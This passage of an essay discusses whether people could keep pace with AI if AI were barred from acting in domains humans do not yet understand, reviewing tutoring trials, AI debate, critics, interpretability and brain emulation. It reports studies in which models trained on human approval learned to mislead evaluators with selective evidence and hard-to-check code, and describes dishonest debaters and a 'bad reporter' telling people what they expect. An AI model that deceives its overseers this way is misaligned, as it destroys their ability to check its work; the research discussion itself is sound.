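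In 2006 the software company SmartBear published an analysis of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, which found that human reviewers missed more defects when they read faster than about 300 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after about an hour, because their attention declined. At 400 lines an hour, reading a program of Bun's size would take about 1,340 hours. One person doing four hours of careful review a day would need 335 working days, and a company would need about 30 such reviewers to finish within 11 working days.

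This does not mean that the rewrite was 30 times too fast to be safe, because a rewritten program is supposed to do what the old one did, and programmers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. They have no old version to compare with an entirely new program, and people who have not read it may not think of the questions that would reveal a bad design.

### Why a theorem is not a domain

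Proving a theorem has hardly any effects outside mathematics. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, nothing changed for bridges, farms or banks, and mathematicians may study it for years without anyone being in danger. If each new theorem counted as a new domain, people would already be hopelessly behind, but a gate on AI's actions could let AI keep producing such proofs.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians would find practical uses once they understood the new ideas. Tao likewise writes that many applications become feasible only after people have fully digested the underlying theory. If people have to apply the ideas themselves, the time they take to understand them also slows the arrival of new domains, and the backlog stays small. But Aaronson points out that people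 could also let AI models understand and apply the ideas. New kinds of action could then arrive before anyone had understood the mathematics behind them.

The HAWK attack came with working code, which shows how quickly a result can be turned into action. But it did not create a domain that people had to learn to judge, because everyone who relies on digital signatures already knows that forgery by strangers is bad. The designers also had a familiar defence, which was to withdraw the scheme before anyone depended on it.

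So the count of theorems greatly overstates the number of new domains, though in other subjects a count of discoveries could understate it. One method for designing microbes might let AI feed crops, break down plastic and treat disease, and people would have different effects to learn about in each case. Physical inventions also need factories, materials and experiments, which may delay them for years after AI has designed them. The mathematics of 2026 shows that AI can discover things much faster than people explain them, but it can't be used to estimate how many domains would be held at a gate.

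### A backlog in numbers

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI becomes able to act in 40 new domains a year and people come to understand 10. The backlog grows by the difference, 30 domains a year, and reaches 150 after five years. If people take domains in order of arrival, the next one to arrive waits 15 years.

Now suppose that the number of new domains doubles every year while people still clear 10.

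| Year | New domains, steady | Backlog, steady | New domains, doubling | Backlog, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| 4 | 40 | 120 | 320 | 560 |
| 5 | 40 | 150 | 640 | 1,190 |

At 10 a year, people would need 119 years to clear the backlog of 1,190. A delay that long would amount to a permanent ban for everyone alive today, even though the rule was meant only to make AI wait.

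The number of closed domains is a poor measure of what people lose, however, because some domains are worth far more than others. Suppose that 10 of each year's 40 domains hold 70% of that year's value. If people open those 10 first, they go without 30% of the value while the other 30 stay closed. If they open 10 at random, they go without 75% on average. A gate may therefore withhold much less value than the number of closed domains suggests, if people choose well which to open first.

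Choosing the most valuable domains helps less as the number of new domains doubles. Suppose the best quarter of any group of domains holds 70% of its value. The best 10 of 160 domains are the best quarter of the best quarter, so they hold 70% of 70%, or 49%. In the fifth year, the best 10 of 640 hold only 70% of that, or 34%. People would go without about two thirds of that year's new value even if they chose the best 10.

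People could not rank the domains perfectly, because they would have to do it before they understood them. A cure for a common cancer would clearly be worth a lot, but the value of a new kind of organism or institution is harder to guess, and an AI's estimate would depend on the same unsettled questions that led people to close the domain. A domain that looked very valuable might turn out to be one that people should never open.

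The model also treats every domain as a separate piece of work. Learning about one soil microbe should make the next easier, and a well-chosen set of questions might open ten domains together. But some delays have little to do with how fast people think. If the panels need to know whether a bacterium survives ten winters, the test will take ten winters no matter how many scientists work on it.

The wait depends most on whether the clearance rate can grow. Suppose it also doubled each year, from 10 to 160 by the fifth year, while arrivals doubled as before. The backlog would still reach 930. If both kept doubling, people would clear 320 domains in the sixth year and 640 in the seventh, so a domain that arrived at the end of the fifth year would wait just under two years rather than more than a century. The delay could be tolerable even if people remained slower than AI, but only if they kept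 getting faster as it did.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect the difference in speed to grow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they wrote that total human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI could do was growing more than 500 times as fast. They argued that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human institutions would not necessarily speed up with it. If events had moved ten times as fast during the Cuban missile crisis, officials would have had about 31 hours, including time for sleep, instead of thirteen days.

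Moorhouse and MacAskill considered whether people could leave most of the resulting problems until trustworthy AI could help solve them. They thought waiting would work for some problems, but that others would arrive before that help did. For still others, the chance to act would end early, because whoever moved first could settle the matter for everyone else. Their examples of urgent problems include new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, the first claims to resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

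A gate could slow some of these by stopping AI from building a new weapon or launching a fleet to claim the asteroids. But other decisions would remain urgent even if every closed domain stayed closed. People would have to decide who controls the gate and what to do if another country seemed to be ignoring it. They might also have to decide how to treat the AI systems doing the studying. If those systems could suffer, leaving the question until people understood more would let the suffering continue.

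In these cases, refusing to decide has effects of its own, so people cannot put the question off. The accelerator design from Christiano's example can wait twenty years, but a government that learns a rival may be using AI to take over its power stations has to respond within a week, with whatever understanding it has. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore recommended preparing before such decisions arrive, for instance by working out how to govern space and how to treat digital beings. This preparation could begin long before AI was able to act in those domains, when people still had years to learn.

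## Whether AI can speed up human understanding

People could learn more in those years if AI helped them. An AI that designs soil microbes could also explain an unfamiliar enzyme to a farmer, find the relevant paper among thousands, or tell a panel which of its assumptions looks weakest. In assisted deliberation, ordinary people learn and decide with this kind of help.

### The price of an explanation

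In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered whether AI assistants could teach people enough about the world to recognise any trick that the SmartVault's AI might play. They assumed that the assistants would work as well as anyone could ask, doing research for people and honestly describing what they found, but still objected that "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly makes slight changes to the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. Nobody has to understand the changes. Scientists also improve their picture of the world, but only by steps they can follow, such as a new hypothesis or an experiment. We have no particular reason to expect both processes to gain the same knowledge for the same effort. An AI that could teach people everything the SmartVault's predictor has learned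 might therefore take far more computation to train than the predictor did.

The report's comparison of protein-folding models shows why explaining a prediction might take more work than making it. To predict a protein's shape, a network only has to find patterns that fit the shapes biologists have already measured. To explain why the protein folds that way, an AI would also have to break the prediction into steps that a biologist could check, and some of the patterns may have no short description. Explanations could then fall further behind predictions each year, even if both kept improving.

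There is a hint of this in chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to how well it plays. People might still be able to learn what the deeper layers contain, but the usual chess terms describe it poorly.

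Christiano and colleagues also reply to their own objection. People could study the finished model instead of rediscovering what the AI knows. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code. Working out the rules of the simulation from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the code and a way to watch it run, we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to tables, trees and other people, and the right answer might be obvious once we found it.

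The mathematics of 2026 partly supports this reply. Number theorists soon worked through the quasi-Riemann proof, but they still cannot explain the proof of the full hypothesis, despite having all of it. Having a finished result to study saves a lot of time if it uses familiar ideas, but perhaps much less if it does not.

People could also misinterpret how the model corresponds to the world. An interpretation that only tells them what they would have believed anyway might look as convincing as the true one, so Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with hoping people would recognise the truth when they saw it. They also considered a more radical shortcut, in which a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best would have no concept of familiar things such as diamonds. Soil scientists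 who adopted such a picture might forecast every measurement correctly but not know how to ask whether a farmer could go back to growing ordinary wheat.

The objection is less serious for a gate than for the problem Christiano and colleagues were trying to solve. They wanted a method that would add only slightly to the cost of training an AI, so that nobody would be tempted to skip it. A society that has already agreed to wait can spend ten times as much on an explanation as on a prediction, at least for something as important as a microbe that will live in its farmland. The people deciding at a gate also need only enough knowledge to judge the outcome, which may be a small part of what the AI knows.

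### Chess champions as students

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that did not seem to occur in human play. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

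They found and taught the ideas as follows:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished them. They treated each such pattern as a concept.
2. They used examples of each concept to train a weaker version of the program, and kept the concept only if the weaker version got better at new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
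3. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's own games.
4. Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or a description for any concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to get Black to advance a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead.

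The four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The one who had solved none of 12 later solved five, while the one with the best initial score improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The grandmasters are among the best players alive, so even a small improvement is striking. But Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

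The grandmasters already knew they wanted to win, and they learned better ways to reach a result that any beginner could judge. The panels in the soil case understood the bacterium's effects but had trouble deciding what would count as a good result. The grandmaster experiment is good evidence that experts can learn ideas from an AI that surpasses them, but it doesn't show whether an AI could help them decide what to aim for.

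### AI tutors in classrooms

Researchers have studied many more students than grandmasters. Two school trials from 2026 found gains of quite different sizes. Both measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 students in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini's messages were mostly guiding questions, and only 2.1% gave a direct solution. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49.

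The report equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. This implies that students in comparable countries normally advance by only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so even a modest gain converts to a lot of time. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some practised with Khan Academy's online lessons and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints rather than answers. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what earlier research would predict for the same lessons without AI.

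The students rarely used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of their messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

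A third trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design the AI tools they thought would best help their classes. Learning improved, but students were no more engaged or satisfied than before. In this trial and the one in Sierra Leone, teachers decided how AI fitted into the lesson. That may help explain why students gained more in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

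Even a very good AI tutor may not make people learn many times faster. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors in preparing students for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. According to Oreopoulos and Low, human tutoring is one of the most effective things a school can do, raising scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. An AI tutor can help far more people at once, which might increase the number of experts even if each still needed years of study.

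### Finishing a task without learning from it

AI can also help so much with a task that people learn little from doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

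The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI's work. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

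Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
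| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so people keener to learn may simply have asked more questions. Still, those who kept thinking for themselves mostly did about as well as people without AI. Only two people did much better, which is weak evidence that AI can speed up this kind of learning.

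The type of help AI gives also affects how much people learn. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that acted as a tutor avoided this harm.

Such a problem would be hard to spot from the work people produce. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 people who practised competitive programming online. Two of them could submit equally good work with AI even if one used it to practise more and the other used it to avoid practice. Yao linked their records to in-person competitions that ban AI, and found patterns suggesting that the qualifying rounds admit the first kind of user and exclude the second. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about AI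 companies, which can tell from their records how people use their skills with AI far more easily than whether they are gaining new ones.

The panels in the soil case would therefore have to defend their rankings without AI. They would need supervision, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about 25% to 35% of participants used AI after being told not to. A panel's unaided ability matters even if it will always have AI available when it makes real decisions. The panel is there to catch mistakes in what an AI proposes, and it may miss them if all of its reasoning comes from the same AI or a similar one.

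### Models that teach people about themselves

Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, has proposed making such lessons a conversation. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim and colleagues describe a language model that actively helps its user understand it. The model estimates what the user knows and expects, and uses this to choose what to explain next. The user gradually comes to understand the model better. A person could have done this by hand for the chess champions, by studying their mistakes and choosing each new puzzle to correct a particular misunderstanding.

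In microscope AI, by contrast, people examine a network's internals without its cooperation. This is slower, but the network cannot mislead them with false explanations. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability trades some completeness for interactivity, and that this makes it less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the lesson and researchers cannot give two people exactly the same lesson and compare the results.

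The SmartVault example shows why deception matters so much here. A teacher needs to know what the student believes, and the bad reporter in that example works by predicting what a person would believe and saying it. An AI that understands its user very well could correct the user's mistakes or confirm them, and the user might find it hard to tell which it was doing. At a gate, people could use such conversations to find promising ideas quickly, but they would then have to test the ideas in some other way, such as by using them to predict new measurements without the AI's help.

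### Arguments that help and arguments that mislead

One way to make an AI's explanations safer is to have another AI argue against them. In AI debate, two systems defend different answers and a person decides between them. When one system points out a flaw in the other's argument, the person may recognise it even if they might never have noticed it alone.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read and quote. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. However, they lacked only information, since they would have understood the stories if they had been able to read them. People deciding whether to let AI act in a new domain may also lack the concepts they need to use the information.

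In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Participants judged the claims after either a debate between two AI systems or a discussion with a single AI adviser. Those who saw a debate were about 10 percentage points more accurate. The advantage was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 points for sceptics, who began with the most mistakes.

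Critics can help in a similar way. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. It caught more errors than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real errors as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

A model's explanations can make people worse judges when no opponent challenges them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. After this training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18 points more often on a programming task. The model had learned to present evidence selectively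 and to write faulty programs that were harder to check. Participants had only a few minutes for each answer, so people with more time might do better.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found the same tension in a much larger study, in which almost 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

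It matters a great deal whether developers reward an AI for convincing people or for helping them reach the right answer. Debate is meant to do the second, but it can fail. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater made an argument so long that the honest debater, despite knowing it was wrong, could not say which step had failed.

All of these researchers could measure accuracy because they already knew the right answers. This meant they could discover that a persuasive model was misleading people, and could have changed its training. No one has a list of right answers about the treated soil's health to compare with the panel's verdict. People could test a debate system on questions they can already settle and hope that it works as well on the others, but the SmartVault's reporter was unreliable because of the same leap from easy cases to hard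 ones.

### Agreement among many people

Even if every expert understood the bacterium, farmers and neighbours would still have to agree on what they wanted from the soil. The best-known attempt to help people reach this kind of agreement is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024).

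Small groups in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those likely to have the widest support. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. A later trial with a representative sample of the UK population had similar results.

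The system worked with the opinions people brought to it and did not check facts or teach anyone about the subject, so a group could agree on a statement that rested on a shared mistake. A statement can also win support by being vague. If farmers and neighbours all agreed that the soil should be "healthy", they would have made no progress. A precise account of what they still disagreed about might be more useful for a gate.

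AI has since helped much larger groups. In early 2025, about 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky proposed ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas in about a month. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise roughly 4,000 proposals, faster than any committee could have read and compared them. Many proposals had very broad support. But the residents were mostly reporting what they already wanted for a familiar town, which takes much less time than working out what to want from something new.

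80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests going further, for example with AI systems that simulate thousands of hours of negotiation to find a deal people would have missed. It calls the field immature and says only a handful of projects are building such tools. A simulated negotiation could produce good terms within minutes, but the people it represented would still need to read them, work out what they were giving up, and decide whether they trusted whoever had run the simulation.

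### How much faster the whole process could be

A simple formula shows how far help with some parts of learning can speed up the whole. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/k. The job as a whole is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

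times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

Suppose people would need ten years to learn to judge a new microbe, and AI can make 80% of that work ten times faster. Eight years of reading, analysis and discussion shrink to about ten months, but the other two years remain. The total is 2.8 years, so the process is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would still take two years, which is five times as fast.

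| Share that AI can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Nobody has measured p or k for a whole domain, and the classroom trials suggest that k for learning itself may be well below ten. The table shows that if AI already makes 80% of the work ten times faster, extending that help to 95% of the work nearly doubles the overall speed, while making the same 80% a hundred times faster adds little. If the number of new domains doubled every year, a one-time 3.6-fold speedup would offset less than two years of that growth.

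Experiments are one part of the work that is hard to speed up. Technicians could freeze and thaw a sealed chamber every week to imitate ten winters in a few months, but they would then have to find out whether ten quick winters affect a microbe the same way ten real ones do. AI can reduce the slow share of the work by choosing better experiments, or by showing that a smaller domain, such as isolated plots, does not depend on the slow result.

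Long-term effects are harder to learn about, because people may not know which effect to look for. Doctors learned to monitor the kidneys of patients on lithium only after some patients had taken it for years. An AI that understood the body well enough might have predicted the kidney damage, but people would have had to decide whether to believe the prediction before any damage appeared.

A slow experiment delays its own domain but doesn't necessarily lower the clearance rate, because the same scientists can study another microbe while the first goes through its winters. In the ten-year example, if the remaining two years are all spent waiting for soil samples, each domain still takes 2.8 years, but AI could let the scientists handle up to ten times as many domains. Helping experts analyse results faster could therefore shrink the backlog even if each domain's wait gets little shorter.

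Agreement is different because it takes up the time of the people who have to agree. If every adult had to study every new domain, a few dozen a year would be too many, however good their tutors were. Randomly chosen panels would need far less of the public's time. A country of 50 million adults that opened 1,000 domains a year and gave each one a panel of 100 people would need 100,000 people a year, or one adult in 500. Everyone else would have to accept the panels' decisions, and AI cannot do that for them. The panels would also have to share their findings, because two microbes that are each harmless in a field might be harmful together.

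## Whether enhanced or simulated people could do the learning

Random panels would spread out the work of understanding new domains, but each member would still think at ordinary human speed. Enhanced deliberation would use faster thinkers, who could be people with altered minds, copies of people running on computers, or simulations of people. They would have to be available before the backlog grew too large, and everyone else would need a reason to accept their judgments.

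### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The parents can then choose to implant the embryo with the highest score. Companies already sell such scores, though according to Live Science (2026) there is no agreement on how accurate a score must be before parents should rely on it.

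The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

i × 15 × √(v/2)

where i is how far the best embryo's score is likely to be above the average, in standard deviations (1.54 for the best of ten), 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves v because siblings have only about half as much genetic variation among them as the whole population.

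A score that explains 12% of the variation would add about 5.7 points with ten embryos and about 9 with a hundred. Branwen's *Embryo selection* puts the upper limit for ten embryos at 9 points and the gain from the best score of 2016 at about 3. Patients produce few eggs and lose embryos at every stage, and allowing for this lowered Branwen's estimate for the 2016 score to below one point.

Scores can also predict differences between siblings less accurately than differences between strangers. As *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, some early scores partly identified people from well-off families, which doesn't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports that a newer score, tested on two groups of siblings, does reflect direct genetic effects. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for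 polygenic embryo selection* still describes embryo selection as having limited use for a continuous trait like IQ, and more use for avoiding some diseases.

A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027. An exceptional student might start research at 20, in 2047, while someone who started at 31, the typical age Jones found for great inventors, would do so in 2058. If the number of new domains doubled every year, it would grow about a millionfold in twenty years, and a few extra IQ points would make no visible difference to the backlog.

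### Smarter people before superintelligence

Some people want much stronger enhancement before anyone builds superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence and suggest making people smarter so that they might eventually work out how to build it safely.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* makes the argument more fully. Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, thinks that getting safely through the creation of superintelligence will require solving philosophical problems that today's people could not solve in the few decades available. The goal is therefore to create many people whose thinking ability is seven standard deviations above average, which would occur about once in a trillion births if ability were normally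 distributed.

Ordinary embryo selection cannot come close to a gain of seven standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen's preferred methods would edit many genes in a stem cell, or select repeatedly among cells or chromosomes in a laboratory, before making an embryo. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could add about 50 IQ points with existing scores, which is about half of seven standard deviations. The main obstacle is that an embryo also needs the right pattern of chemical marks controlling which genes are active, and nobody yet knows how to produce that pattern reliably. Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects much smaller gains because many of the relevant genes act in childhood.

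Benson-Tilsen accepts that the children would take a long time to grow up, but thinks there is probably enough time, and adds that delaying AI helps only if people have some way out of the problem. Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to lower the risk from AI, but invites counterarguments.

Most important for a gate, this plan needs a long delay in AI development. It gives people something useful to do during a halt they have already secured, but it could not help them keep up with AI over the next ten years.

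### Faster connections to computers

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons, and a program translates them into cursor movements or text. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the best rate for Neuralink's implant at 8 bits per second. Blackwell (2026) describes a paralysed man who typed 22 words a minute by imagining he was tapping keys. He produced slightly less than 2 bits per second, by a measure that gives a fast typist 10.

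The company Paradromics has reached much higher rates in preclinical tests of its device, though not yet in patients. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) report the tests in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*. The company has since given a patient its first long-term implant, but nobody had yet shown the implant working when The Next Web covered the operation in *Neuralink finally has a real rival*.

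These implants could greatly help people who cannot move or speak, but they offer much less to a panel member who can already talk. Suppose a soil ecologist spends 5% of her working time typing and speaking. An implant that made both instantaneous would make her only about 5% faster overall, because it would not speed up the rest of her work, including working out what to say.

Sending information into the brain faster might not help either, since the senses already take in far more than people can use. Benson-Tilsen points out that programmers don't know what a computer should send to a brain to help it think, and sees more promise in connecting distant parts of the same brain, or two people's brains, because neurons may be able to learn how to use the new connections. But a large effect would probably take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and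 their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Implants already help restore communication, but there is no good basis for predicting when they might speed up understanding.

### Copying a brain into a computer

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal processes. To make one, scientists would have to record the brain's activity, map its connections and build a working model from both. The mapping destroys the brain, so they would have to do it after death.

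Zanichelli and colleagues found substantial progress in small animals. Scientists have complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and models based on the fly's map can predict how some of its neurons respond to taste or touch. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell them apart. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre, and its first release included only 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000. A high-resolution scan of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

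A working brain model can look more complete than it is. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, cleaned itself and ate. The company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the brain model only sent commands such as "go forward", while the legs were moved by separate software that could already produce walking. A few simple rules in place of the brain could have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

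Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but these models do not copy any particular person's brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer. They generated the individual connections at random to fit statistics from brain scans. The connections never change, so the model cannot learn about a new domain, as a simulated person would need to.

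If scientists could faithfully emulate a human brain, the emulation's speed would depend on how much detail it needed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations for each second of brain activity. The supercomputer El Capitan can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lowest estimate, it could in theory run one person about 1,700 times as fast as real life, but at the highest it would need about 18,000 years to simulate one second of brain activity.

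Adding computers speeds up a simulated brain less than one would expect from these figures, because the parts of the brain have to keep exchanging signals. When Feng and colleagues ran a model of half a brain on eight times as many machines, it was only about 5.7 times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a whole human-sized brain that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. Extra computers may therefore do more to increase the number of emulated people than to make each one think faster.

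The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists expect to emulate a fruit fly and a young zebrafish within three to eight years, and a human brain in a few decades. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. AI might speed up this research, but an emulation would not speed up everything at a gate. An emulated person living 1,000 times as fast as everyone else would still wait 10,000 subjective years to find out whether a microbe survived ten winters.

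### Predicting what people would conclude

An AI might predict what people would think after a long period of reflection, without scanning their brains. Christiano's chain of delegation depends on predictions like this. Simulating deliberation this way needs no new biology, so people could try it much sooner than brain emulation.

Basic simulations of real people already exist. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. They reported in 2024 that the model matched people's answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. But people could answer those questions without learning anything new, whereas at a gate the AI would have to predict what they would think after learning things that might change their minds.

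Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of how this could go wrong. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible memory. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

Researchers could test an AI's predictions against real deliberations that last a day or a month, but not against 500 years of deliberation, since nobody has ever thought for that long. An AI that predicted the conclusions people would actually reach and one that predicted whatever people would find convincing today might do equally well on every available test, as with the SmartVault's reporter.

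Asking real people also teaches them. The farmers in the soil case came to understand their own fields better, and could use that understanding to judge the next proposal. If an AI had predicted their verdict instead, they would have had an answer but been no better able to judge the next microbe. A very detailed prediction might even contain simulated people who could suffer, and a gate would keep AI out of that domain until people understood it.

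### Whether faster thinkers still share people's values

Suppose scientists emulate a soil ecologist and run the emulation 1,000 times faster than real time. After a year, which gives her a thousand years of thought, she reports that the meadow flowers don't matter and that farmers should release the bacterium. Her old neighbours, who love the flowers, must decide whether she has learned something that would have changed their minds too, or has stopped caring about what they care about. They can't compare her with the original ecologist, who died before the scan.

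The neighbours could try to check her reasoning, but if ten such ecologists each wrote one page per subjective week, they would produce 520,000 pages in a year, which would take one person about nine years of full-time work to read. A summary would be quicker to read, but the neighbours would have to trust her to include anything that might make them object. If they insisted on understanding the case for themselves, AI could again enter new domains only as fast as ordinary people could learn.

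They could defer to her instead, as people often defer to doctors and judges. If her past forecasts were accurate, they would have good reason to trust her about where the bacterium will spread, but not to believe that she still wanted what they wanted. They could test her with moral questions they already know how to answer, but she would remember what her neighbours used to think and could give the answers they hoped to hear. If they let her decide anyway, the gate would depend on whether people had chosen the right delegates rather than on whether they understood the domain.

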